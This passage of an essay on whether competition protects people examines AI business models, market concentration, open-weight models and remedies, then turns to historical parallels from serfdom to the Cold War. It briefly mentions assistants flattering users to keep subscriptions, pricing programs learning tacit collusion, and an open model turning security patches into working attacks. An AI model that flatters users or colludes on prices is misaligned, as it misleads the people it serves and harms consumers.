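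Advertising adds a second problem, because the company then earns money from people's attention and from knowing what they want. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in 2026. The ads appear for free users and for people on the cheapest plan, which costs $8 a month, but not for people on the $20 plan. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. Anthropic responded with Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots and promised to keep Claude free of them.

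Competition between these two business models gives people a choice, which is good for anyone who can afford it. But among free services funded by ads, competition can make things worse. Suppose two companies offer free assistants, and competition forces each to spend all its revenue from users on improving its assistant. One company uses people's conversations to choose ads and earns $30 a year per user. The other doesn't use the conversations and earns $20. The first company can spend $10 more per user on computing power, so it can offer better answers. Users notice the better answers at once but can hardly tell what either company does with their data, so they move to the first company, and the second has to copy it or shrink.

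More companies wouldn't reduce data collection, because each would face the same choice about whether to collect it. The same is true of design tricks that keep people chatting for longer, if longer chats mean more ads. If the only two companies in a market merged, the pressure to collect data could even fall, though the merged company might collect it anyway because users would have no alternative. A rule that binds every company would help, as would some way for users to see how a company treats their data before they choose it. Users might then switch over large differences in privacy, as they already do over large differences in quality.

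Subscriptions avoid part of this problem. A company that charges a customer $20 a month however much she uses the product has no direct reason to waste her time. It may even prefer that she get what she needs and log off, since it has to pay for the computing power behind each answer. But she still has to want to renew, so flattery can be profitable under either business model.

### What can free users withhold?

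In February 2026, OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, so about 17 in 18 users paid nothing. Estimates of how many Americans pay for AI range from 2% of households (PNC) to 4.5% of consumers (PYMNTS, *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses*, 2026). Even an enthusiast interviewed by New England Public Media (2026), who spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini, thought free AI was good enough for most people.

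According to Egan and colleagues, consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, so most of its money came from the small minority of users who subscribed. Anthropic got only about 20% of its revenue from consumers and depends more on the businesses that buy its models.

A free user can still withhold a few things:

- **Future payments.** She might subscribe one day, and a company that loses her now loses that chance. This is probably the main reason for serving people at a loss.
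- **Attention.** Once a service carries ads, each hour she spends elsewhere costs it a little money.
- **Data.** Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't train their models on business customers' data, which makes conversations with consumers more valuable for improving them. Several assistants also let people opt out of training, so she can withhold data without leaving.
- **Numbers.** A company that is raising money from investors wants to report a growing audience.

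One user's conversations make almost no difference to a model that trains on millions of others, and the chance that she will subscribe may be a few percent. In the bidding model, her switching cost is close to zero, but so is her value to the company, v. For a heavy user who sees no ads and will never pay, v may well be negative, because every answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for. Advertising makes her worth keeping, so the company loses something if she leaves, but it also gives the company a reason to exploit her attention.

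Free users could gain more from acting together, as the protest in February showed, or from sharing a product with people who pay. Subscribers who compare services push companies to build better models, which free users often get later or in a limited form. But sharing a product protects free users only weakly, because an AI company always knows who is paying. It can show ads only to free users, give them a cheaper model when demand is high, or restore GPT-4o only for subscribers, without putting any subscriptions at risk.

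Even companies with only a weak motive to please their users may serve them quite well, because AI is cheap to provide. If a free user is worth a few dollars a year to a company and a useful answer costs a fraction of a cent, that pays for a great many answers. The surveys of AI users suggest that she may value those answers at far more than they cost. The same few dollars would buy very little housing or medical care.

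## What would free AI companies from having to compete for users?

AI companies could stop competing for users if most of their rivals disappeared, if users found it too hard to leave, or if the companies made so much money elsewhere that users hardly mattered. None of this has happened yet. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in a June 2026 policy brief, up from 9 at the beginning of 2024. The number whose models offer the best quality for their price has risen from two to eight in three years, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But these developers depend on much more concentrated markets for chips, cloud computing and distribution.

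### The cost of computing power

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the cost per customer falls as a company gains customers. Suppose AI customers bring in a total of $50 billion a year after the cost of serving them, and keeping up with the best models costs a company $10 billion a year. The market can then support five companies. If keeping up costs $25 billion, it can support two, or perhaps only one if competition between two would lower prices. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found significant economies of scale of this kind, which may concentrate the market in fewer companies.

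The costs are rising. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and should make $660 billion in 2026. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the chips that train and run most AI models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74% of the cloud market. Those three cloud companies also make models, so a newcomer often has to rent computing power from a competitor.

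High costs haven't kept newcomers out so far. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI seemed likely to dominate the market in 2023. By autumn 2024 many models had caught up with GPT-4, and in January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released one that was reportedly as good and had cost a tenth as much to train.

Scarce computing power could hurt users even if no company leaves the market. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Suppose a company's data centres are full, and businesses will pay two cents for each answer. A free user who brings in half a cent of advertising per answer then costs the company 1.5 cents in lost sales each time. The company gained from serving her when it had spare capacity, but now it would rather she went elsewhere,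 and so would its rivals if they are short of chips too.

### Runaway leads and models the public can't use

A company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away from the others. Suppose it is four months ahead when its research becomes five times as fast. When its rivals reach the same point four months later, it has made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old pace. Even if they then speed up just as much and stay four months behind, the gap in ability is five times as large as before.

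80,000 Hours think a large enough lead of this kind could become permanent, though they also say the acceleration might not last, which would let the others catch up. The history of AI is mildly reassuring, because Google looked like the clear leader in the 2010s and OpenAI overtook it. But people did most of the research then, and they could change employers and take what they knew with them.

A company with a big lead might not sell its best model. It might earn more by using the model to design drugs or trade shares, and selling access would help rivals copy it. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had a good safety reason, but the OECD warns that selective access can also favour large companies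 in fields such as finance and cybersecurity.

The public might still get excellent service in such a world. Several companies could compete to sell people weaker assistants while keeping the best models for their own use. Users would have leverage over the price of the weaker assistants but very little over what the companies did with the stronger models. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme version in which AI companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and could in effect go on strike against a whole country by denying it access. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely and says it depends on frontier AI remaining expensive and hard to copy.

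Competition limits how long companies can withhold their best models. If two companies have equally good secret models, either can win customers by releasing its own. Withholding models therefore works best for a company that is far ahead, or for a few companies that all prefer to do so.

### Phones, search and office software

Most people reach an AI assistant through a phone, a browser or an office program that another company controls. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that a good AI product may struggle to reach customers if the owners of these channels also sell AI.

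WhatsApp is a recent example. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed the app's terms for businesses to ban general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026. This pushed out ChatGPT and left Meta's own assistant in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change in December, and the European Commission opened an investigation.

Companies can also bundle AI with something people already need. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its office software for home users and raised the price of one Australian plan from A$109 to A$159 a year. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had not told about 2.7 million customers that they could keep the old plan at the old price. Customers saw that option only after they began to cancel. Microsoft later apologised and offered refunds.

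Control of these channels doesn't guarantee success, since ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a phone or an office suite behind it. The research centre ICLE argues that regulators should judge each integration on its merits and not simply reapply the rules they wrote for older platforms. That seems reasonable for chatbots that only answer questions. But an assistant that books trips and sends messages needs much deeper access to the phone, and the phone's maker can give its own assistant more access than anyone else's.

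### Stakes, mergers and tacit collusion

Cloud companies own parts of the AI developers they compete with. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and both Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of a rival developer, and a customer is worth $100 a year to whichever company gets her. If she leaves for the developer, the cloud company gets $15 back through its stake. If it also makes $20 by renting the developer the computing power to serve her, losing her costs it only $65, so it has less reason to compete for her.

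In a January 2025 report, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, examined three such partnerships. The cloud companies had gained some rights of consultation or control, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. But the investment also funded competition, since Anthropic might never have become a serious rival to OpenAI without Amazon and Google.

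A merger removes a rival completely. If half the customers who leave a company after a price increase go to one competitor, buying that competitor lets the company keep the profit on those customers. Companies can get a similar result without a formal takeover. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

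Companies can also keep prices high without making an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose *n* identical companies share the monopoly profit equally. If one undercuts the others, it takes the whole profit for a month, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Cooperating is more profitable if each company values next month's profit at more than 1 − 1/*n* of this month's. That threshold is 50% for two companies and 87.5% for eight. Real companies care about next month almost as much as this one, so in theory even eight could keep prices high.

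AI companies would find it difficult to collude at the moment. The OECD finds that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months, and a company with a much better new model gains a lot by breaking an agreement. Several companies charge about $20 a month for their main plans, but they keep improving what customers get for it. Collusion would become easier if progress slowed or if software set the prices. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025) describes who should be liable in such cases as an open question. Companies could also settle on the same poor privacy terms, which regulators would find harder to notice than a high price.

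### Assistants that remember their users

An AI assistant becomes more useful as it learns about a person's work, health and family, and a user who switches to another company loses some of that benefit. Suppose she would need ten hours to teach a new assistant the same things, and she values her time at $12 an hour. If she expects to use the new assistant for a year, switching costs her the equivalent of $10 a month. Her current company could then charge $30 a month for a service that its rivals sell for $20.

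Asoni and colleagues give three reasons why large internet companies became hard to challenge: people joined networks their friends were on, data from users improved the product, and new companies couldn't undercut a price of zero. In 2025, they thought all three were largely absent from generative AI. (Three of the four authors have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases.) Their point about prices has dated quickly, because most people now use AI for free and ChatGPT carries ads. They also accepted that personal data could make large AI companies hard to challenge too.

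Memory probably doesn't do much yet to keep users from switching assistants. In 2026, Anthropic released a tool for people who want to switch to Claude. They paste a request into their old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about them, and they give the result to Claude. This works well for facts such as a user's job or allergies. It would be much harder to switch from an agent that has permission to use someone's email, bank and calendar and has spent a year learning how they like things done.

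### When AI concentrates other markets

AI could also change how much choice people have among shops, employers and everything else. Two economic models give quite different impressions of this, mainly because they make opposite assumptions about who sells the AI.

Athey and Scott Morton assume a single foreign AI company that sells to businesses. It charges each business a fixed access fee plus a usage fee, and the money leaves the country. Businesses in one sector replace all their unskilled workers with AI, and those workers crowd into the other sector, where their wages fall.

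The effect on the country's real income is the product of three ratios:

(old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, F is a business's other fixed costs, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how easily customers switch between businesses. Suppose α is a half, σ is 3, AI cuts unit costs by 20%, and φ is a quarter of F. Cheaper production raises real income by about 12%, but the fee drives out a fifth of the businesses, and the loss of variety reduces the gain to about 6%. A fall of roughly 5% in national income would cancel the remaining gain.

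In this model, displaced workers can lose when businesses adopt AI and again when the monopolist raises its price, because a small price rise makes goods more expensive without bringing their jobs back. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the monopolist raises the other.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), written at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, instead assumes that there are many AI makers and that new ones can enter. It studies competition among the firms that buy AI. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first and gain market share. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of that share. Market concentration rises and then falls, peaking when about 15% of firms use AI. About 18% of American firms now use it.

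Their data fit this fairly well. From 2010 to 2018, industries where job advertisements increasingly asked for AI skills also became more concentrated, but from 2019 to 2025 there was almost no relationship. Prices may still keep rising relative to costs, because firms don't pass on all of their savings. Calligaris and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in the age of AI*, also found in data on firms that generative AI seems to offer openings to smaller firms, but that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is.

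These results are compatible. Firooz and colleagues assume that the AI industry stays competitive, so their results can't show that it will. If one AI company gained the power to charge a large access fee, the fee would act like a higher cost of adoption, and small firms would be the first to give up AI. The fall in concentration that Firooz and colleagues expect would then probably reverse.

### What happened at Facebook

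Facebook is the best-known case of a company treating its users worse as its rivals faded. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), the lawyer Dina Srinivasan argues that Facebook first won users from the larger MySpace partly by promising more privacy. In 2004 only people with a university email address could join, and the privacy policy promised not to use cookies to collect private information.

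In 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. Users were furious, and Facebook apologised and later closed it. In 2010 it introduced the Like button, which other websites could add to their pages and which also let Facebook see who visited them. Facebook said it wouldn't use this to track people for advertising, but in 2014 it announced that it would. By then MySpace had collapsed, Google was closing its network Orkut, and Facebook had bought Instagram and agreed to buy WhatsApp. Srinivasan concludes that Facebook's monopoly let it take more data from users than it could have under competition.

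Users also lost a formal say in Facebook's policies. After a protest in 2009, the company let them vote on policy changes and agreed to be bound by the result if 30% of users took part. In 2012 it held a vote on whether to end this system. Of the 670,000 people who voted, about 88% wanted to keep it, but turnout was less than 1% of users, so Facebook ended it.

Srinivasan's reading is open to several objections. Facebook launched Beacon while MySpace was still a strong rival, so competition hadn't stopped it from trying to track people. Smartphones and better advertising technology made tracking much more profitable over the same years. News sites and free games, which have plenty of competitors, also track people. Many users also seem to care less about privacy than they say they do, and Facebook improved in other ways.

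Facebook may not have been a monopoly either. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time. But the ruling was about whether Meta has a monopoly now, so it doesn't settle whether Facebook had one in 2014, before TikTok existed.

The timing fits Srinivasan's account, but it can't prove that losing rivals caused the change. The case is better evidence that a promise made to attract users may not last once leaving is hard. People couldn't easily leave Facebook because their friends were there. To do the same, an AI company would need some other hold on its users, such as its memory of them or control of their phones.

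### Open-weight models as an outside option

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. It gives people an alternative even if every company that sells AI treats them badly. A downloaded model works just as well for someone no company would bother to serve, and the company that made it can't raise its price or take it back. No other outside option in the AI market has all of these advantages, so the quality of open models matters a great deal.

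Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three. The lag seems to be longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and related skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see.

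Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, shows a similar pattern. The table gives some of the scores Amazon (2026) published.

| Model | Weights | Public coding test (DeepSWE) | Amazon's private coding test | Amazon's test of very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open | 74% | 65% | 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Open | 78% | 59% | 13% |
| GLM 5.3 (China) | Open | 70% | 44% | 10% |
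| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71% | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75% | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | 69% | 55% | 7% |

Kimi beats both Claude models on the public test but loses badly to them on the private ones. Ergo is clearly better than GPT-5.5, one of the best models on sale in April, so the public can now download a better model than the one it had to pay OpenAI for less than eight months ago. That is probably good enough for most everyday questions. It is less reassuring when two sides compete, for example if a tenant's AI has to argue with a landlord's better one.

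Most people would have to rent an open-weight model as large as Amazon's Ergo from a hosting company. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 17 of the best gaming graphics cards. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $3 per million that it writes, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Someone who had it read a million tokens and write 200,000 each month would pay $1.60. Smaller models can run at home, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier.

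Somebody also has to pay for the next open model, and the companies that do so have their own reasons. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo on its own chips. The Rundown AI reports that other hosting companies need Amazon's agreement if they have revenue of more than $20 million a year, which limits how far large rivals can undercut it. Companies also change their minds. Alibaba, which has released many open models, keeps some of its strongest ones closed, and Meta, once the main American supporter of open models, released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without the weights. (An open version now exists, but it scored only 28% on Amazon's private coding test.)

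Many of the best open models are Chinese, which makes them vulnerable to politics. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that there was no general ban by October, though there were limits on government purchases. In November, new American rules restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

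American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Zhou describes new safeguards at Anthropic, which said that others had tried to copy Claude on an industrial scale. If companies kept their best models private, users would most need open models as an alternative, but those models would fall further behind to the extent that they rely on distillation.

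Governments may also restrict open models for safety reasons, since users can remove the models' safeguards. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. A ban wouldn't delete the copies people already have, but those copies would slowly fall behind newer models.

### Which remedies would help?

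Each of the main remedies restores a different part of what competition needs to protect people.

| Remedy | Condition it helps restore | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data portability | A way out | A general legal right since 2018 | No general federal right; some state laws |
| Interoperability | A way out and rival bidders | Duties for the largest platforms | Some court orders and state laws |
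| Antitrust | Rival bidders | Investigations, fines and merger control | Lawsuits and merger control |

**Data portability** lets people take their data with them when they leave a service. European law already gives people the right to receive the data they have provided in a form that computers can read. Regulators generally interpret this right as excluding what a company has inferred about them, which could be much of what makes an assistant's memory valuable. Portability also doesn't help people who have no better alternative.

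**Interoperability** means that products from different companies work together, so people can leave a company without losing everything connected to it. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other services that ask. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features available to its own assistant. Utah has passed a law requiring social networks to let users move their data and connections to other services.

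Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a company's service without its permission. In *Balance of Power* (2025), he argues that platforms exploit people largely through the apps and pages they control, so a different app could let people stay on the network and avoid much of the exploitation. Anthropic's memory tool is a mild example, because it didn't need OpenAI's agreement. AI should make such products much easier to build, because an agent can use almost any website that a person can.

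The law often favors platforms that want to block outside services, even when their users have chosen those services. Power Ventures let people read their messages from several social networks in one place, and Facebook sued it. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that Power had broken a federal hacking law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Giving outside services access to a platform also carries risks. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never installed the app that collected it, which Facebook had allowed onto its platform.

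**Antitrust** can preserve rivals by blocking mergers and exclusive deals. An American court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In 2025, the judge banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. This helps rival AI companies reach people, although Google can still pay to make its products the default.

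But antitrust is slow. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, the FTC sued in 2020, and the judge ruled in 2025. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could build an unbeatable lead in far less time. Acting early can also discourage investment, because investors fund new models partly in the hope of large profits.

Competition authorities can also help ensure that companies keep offering users good terms. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised ads. Meta should have offered them a free option that used less of their data, a requirement that protects even users who would never leave.

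None of these remedies gives a company a reason to compete for people who have no money to spend. Athey and Scott Morton would combine limits on AI fees with policies that keep displaced workers earning, such as public spending on teaching, nursing and care. This would keep people valuable as customers as long as there are jobs that machines can't do better and more cheaply.

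## Has rivalry between states made them treat people better?

Rivalry has sometimes made states treat people better, usually when they needed people's work or feared a revolt. But a ruler who needs people can also stop them from leaving, which may be easier than treating them well.

### Lords and peasants after the Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population from 1348 to 1350. Land became plentiful and workers scarce, so lords had to compete for workers. Medieval lords are a fair stand-in for states, since they held courts, collected dues and controlled who could leave. Many peasants were serfs, who needed their lord's permission to move, but they could often slip away to an empty farm or a town where people asked few questions.

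The English government tried to stop employers bidding for workers. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at pre-plague levels, made people without other work accept what employers offered, and punished both workers who left before their term was up and employers who paid too much. Landowners as a group gained from low wages, but each could do better by quietly paying a little extra to get the harvest in. With thousands of employers, an informal agreement could not hold, so they needed a law. The courts punished many workers and may have slowed the rise in pay. By the middle of the fifteenth century, though, labourers earned far more in real terms than before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom had largely disappeared from England.

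Labour was also scarce in sixteenth-century Russia, but peasants there lost their freedom to move. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) gave the classic explanation. Suppose good land is free, and a family that farms it produces 100 bushels of grain a year. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 100 bushels, so the landowner makes nothing. Giving landowners all the land hardly helps them while land is plentiful, because they still have to outbid each other for workers. But if the government forbids peasants to move, a landowner can leave a family the 40 bushels it needs to survive and keep the other 60. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

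Russian peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs a hundred years later. The government needed soldiers, because Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 and fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. It couldn't pay its army out of taxes, so it gave soldiers estates and expected the peasants there to support them. Richer landowners then lured the peasants away with privileges and protection, and from 1552 the newly conquered lands along the Volga attracted many more. The soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Even peasants who stayed had a reason to object when others left, because a village owed its taxes collectively and had to cover the share of anyone who was gone.

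Russian peasants got better terms because lords competed for them, but rivalry between states gave the government a reason to end the lords' competition. Changing rulers wouldn't necessarily have helped the peasants. When leaders of the Russian gentry negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the throne, they demanded a clause forbidding peasants to move.

Domar admitted that his model couldn't explain why serfdom failed to return in England after the plague. He considered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. His best guess was that landowners couldn't unite politically behind a ban on peasants moving. The plague probably hit some estates harder than others, and lords who had lost most of their workers would have wanted peasants to be free to move, at least for a while.

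Other scholars disagree about the effects of labour scarcity. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) describes how Postan, and later North and Thomas, argued that empty farms and urban workshops gave peasants better alternatives after the plague, which weakened serfdom. Robert Brenner denied that scarcity explained much, because western and eastern Europe both lost people but only the east ended up with stronger serfdom. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie used data from 1757 on 11,349 Bohemian villages and found that scarcer labour led, on balance, to more coercion. But Bohemian lords already had serfs and the legal power to coerce them, so this result is probably more relevant to Russia than to England.

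The bidding model makes these views easier to reconcile. Scarcity raises a worker's value, v, so a rival lord would offer her more, but her present lord would also gain more by making her switching cost, c, infinite. What happens to her then depends largely on whether the lords can agree to stop workers from leaving and have a government able to enforce the agreement.

Domar also worked out when owners would let their serfs go. Suppose a free worker produces 100 bushels and demands 80, while a serf produces only 70 but can be kept on 40. The owner gets 30 from the serf and 20 from the free worker, so he prefers serfs. If the population then grows until free workers will accept 45 bushels, the owner gets 55 from each and does better by hiring them. In Domar's account, peasants in a crowded country become free "provided they stay poor". Labour-replacing AI would also push wages down, and it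 would remove the main reasons both for holding people captive and for competing for them.

### Fear of revolution

In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that the Russian Revolution of 1917 frightened elites in other countries into making concessions. Elites dislike paying for social programmes but would rather pay than lose everything, so they make concessions when workers look able and willing to revolt. In 1919 the Bolsheviks founded the Comintern, an international organisation of revolutionary parties, which made revolts abroad look more likely to succeed.

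The main case is Norway, where radicals took over the Labour Party in 1918 and brought it into the Comintern the next year. Parliament had refused to pass an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915, but passed one unanimously in 1919. It also adopted proportional representation, after an election in which Labour won 18 seats but would have won 41 in proportion to its share of the vote. Rasmussen and Knutsen recount in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* that the head of the main employers' federation said the federation had to give up some of its old principles. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister expected a civil war and set out who would take over if a coup removed the government.

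By 1924 the fear had passed. The eight-hour day and the new voting system, which were already law, survived, but politicians shelved plans they had only discussed, such as taking industry into public ownership.

Rasmussen and Knutsen also compared 87 countries. They treated an invitation to the Comintern's first meeting as a sign of a serious revolutionary threat, because the Bolsheviks invited only groups they considered truly radical. In 1919 the normal working week for factory workers was 10.8 hours shorter in countries with an invited group than elsewhere, or 11.4 hours after adjusting for income and population. Some of the difference remained at the end of the Cold War. The size of the gap depends partly on the decision to count countries with no legal limit as having a 72-hour week, but the finding holds under other assumptions.

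There are other possible explanations for the changes around 1919. The First World War had just ended, and governments may have owed something to the people who fought it. Socialist parties entered government in many European countries, and the new International Labour Organization promoted common standards. Some employers also favoured social insurance because workers are more willing to learn specialised skills if losing their jobs won't ruin them. Norway stayed neutral in the war, so a debt to those who fought is a less likely explanation there, and the international comparison adjusts for several of the others.

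The effect of fear of revolution is harder to separate from that of the labour movement's ordinary strength. A country whose workers were radical enough to get an invitation might have won shorter hours through strikes anyway. The Norwegian records help because politicians and employers often explained why they had changed their minds.

Moscow's rivalry with the capitalist countries helped Norwegian workers by strengthening their voice at home. They could therefore benefit without any realistic prospect of leaving, and without Moscow trying to attract them as residents.

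### The welfare race

After 1945, the West faced a bloc of communist countries that claimed to have abolished unemployment. The historian Eric Hobsbawm credited fear of communism with most of what made Western democracy worth living in, including the welfare state. Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, were the first to test this idea statistically. Using data from 1961 to 1989 on 16 Western European countries and five communist ones (the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria), they examined whether social spending in one bloc rose after it had risen in the other.

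They predicted the yearly change in each country's social spending, as a share of its economy, from the average change in the rival bloc. They adjusted for economic growth, income, employment, the number of old people and how much the country already spent. In five of the six main versions of the test, spending in one bloc had a statistically significant effect on spending in the other. The effect seemed larger after a delay of a year, which makes sense because new programmes take time to show up in budgets. It also remained after they adjusted for the oil crises and for countries copying others in their own bloc.

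Other results fit the theory less well. The effect was strong in the 1970s, weaker in the 1980s and absent in the 1960s. Countries near the other bloc responded no more than distant ones, although people near the border could often watch the other side's television. In the Western countries alone, there was no clear effect over the whole period, and strong communist parties didn't make governments respond more.

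Obinger and Schmitt suggest that rivalry in the 1960s was mainly military. Alternatively, both blocs may have faced similar pressures in the 1970s, and statistical adjustments can only partly remove the effects of those pressures. The data also start in 1961, so they miss the preceding 15 years, when Western governments were probably most afraid of communism.

A later survey, *The Impact of System Competition on Social Policy* (Obinger, 2025), concludes that rivalry affected the East much more than the West. Communist governments couldn't claim to have won a fair election, had promised workers a better life, and ruled people who knew that Westerners were richer. *Kampf der Systeme?* (Torp, 2024) found the same difference between East and West German pension policy. Western governments also had voters to please and fast-growing economies to tax, so they might have built large welfare states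 without a communist rival.

In the United States, rivalry even worked against welfare. Obinger describes how conservatives attacked social programmes as a step towards socialism, while anti-communist investigations targeted officials who favoured reform.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments cut some welfare programmes and expanded others. If fear of communism had been sustaining these programmes, one might have expected them to shrink. But by then they had millions of beneficiaries who could vote, so they may have lasted beyond the rivalry that helped create them.

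### The Cold War and American desegregation

The Cold War also gave the American government a reason to care how foreigners saw its treatment of Black Americans. As colonies in Asia and Africa became independent, both superpowers wanted their support, and racial segregation made the United States look hypocritical. Most Black Americans could not realistically move abroad. Millions had moved from the South to northern cities, where they could vote, but Washington was competing mainly for the approval of people overseas.

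Dudziak's *Brown as a Cold War Case* (2004) places *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, in its Cold War setting. In December 1952 the Justice Department submitted a brief supporting the Black families who brought the case. The brief asked the Court to view discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny", a line that opens Dudziak's earlier article, *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*. It also warned that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" (Inkstick, *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education*), and used a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who wrote that the damage to foreign relations was getting worse (Legal History Blog, 2009).

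This is good evidence of why the government took the side it did, but much weaker evidence of why the Court ruled as it did. Dudziak acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that the justices discussed foreign relations, according to SuperSummary's guide to her book *Cold War Civil Rights*. Black lawyers and families had also spent years building the legal case against segregation, and they might have won without the Cold War. Segregationists used the Cold War in their arguments too, accusing civil rights activists of communist ties and saying that integration would create the discord the Soviets wanted.

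The 1954 ruling against school segregation led to very little integration at first. Almost ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share rose quickly only after Congress, under pressure from mass protests, allowed the government in 1964 to withhold federal money from segregated schools. The ruling could improve America's image abroad even if the schools stayed segregated. A government that wants foreigners' approval has more reason to change the things they hear about.

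Military service gave Black Americans a more direct kind of leverage. In 1948 the labour leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to organise resistance to the draft unless the armed forces ended segregation. President Truman ordered equal treatment in the forces that July. (Truman also needed Black votes in that year's election, so Randolph's threat can't take all the credit.)

### East Germany before and after the Wall

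East and West Germany competed for people much more directly. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens, so those who reached it could stay and work, and until August 1961 they could get there by crossing into West Berlin. In 1953, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, announced a broad welfare reform, partly to keep the country attractive to East Germans.

Obinger and Schmitt say about 3.6 million people left East Germany before the Wall was built, while Obinger later put the number at about three million. These estimates are equal to roughly a sixth to a fifth of the country's 1950 population. Most of those who left were young and highly skilled, and East Germany was already short of workers.

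All four conditions for competition to protect people held in Germany before the Berlin Wall. East Germans had another state to go to, leaving was easy, both states wanted workers, and West German citizenship made the West's offer lasting. The East German government tried to compete. In 1950 it introduced a right to work, financial support for children and better protection for working mothers, and it told its citizens that life was much worse in the West. But its economy couldn't match West German living standards, so the government built the Wall.

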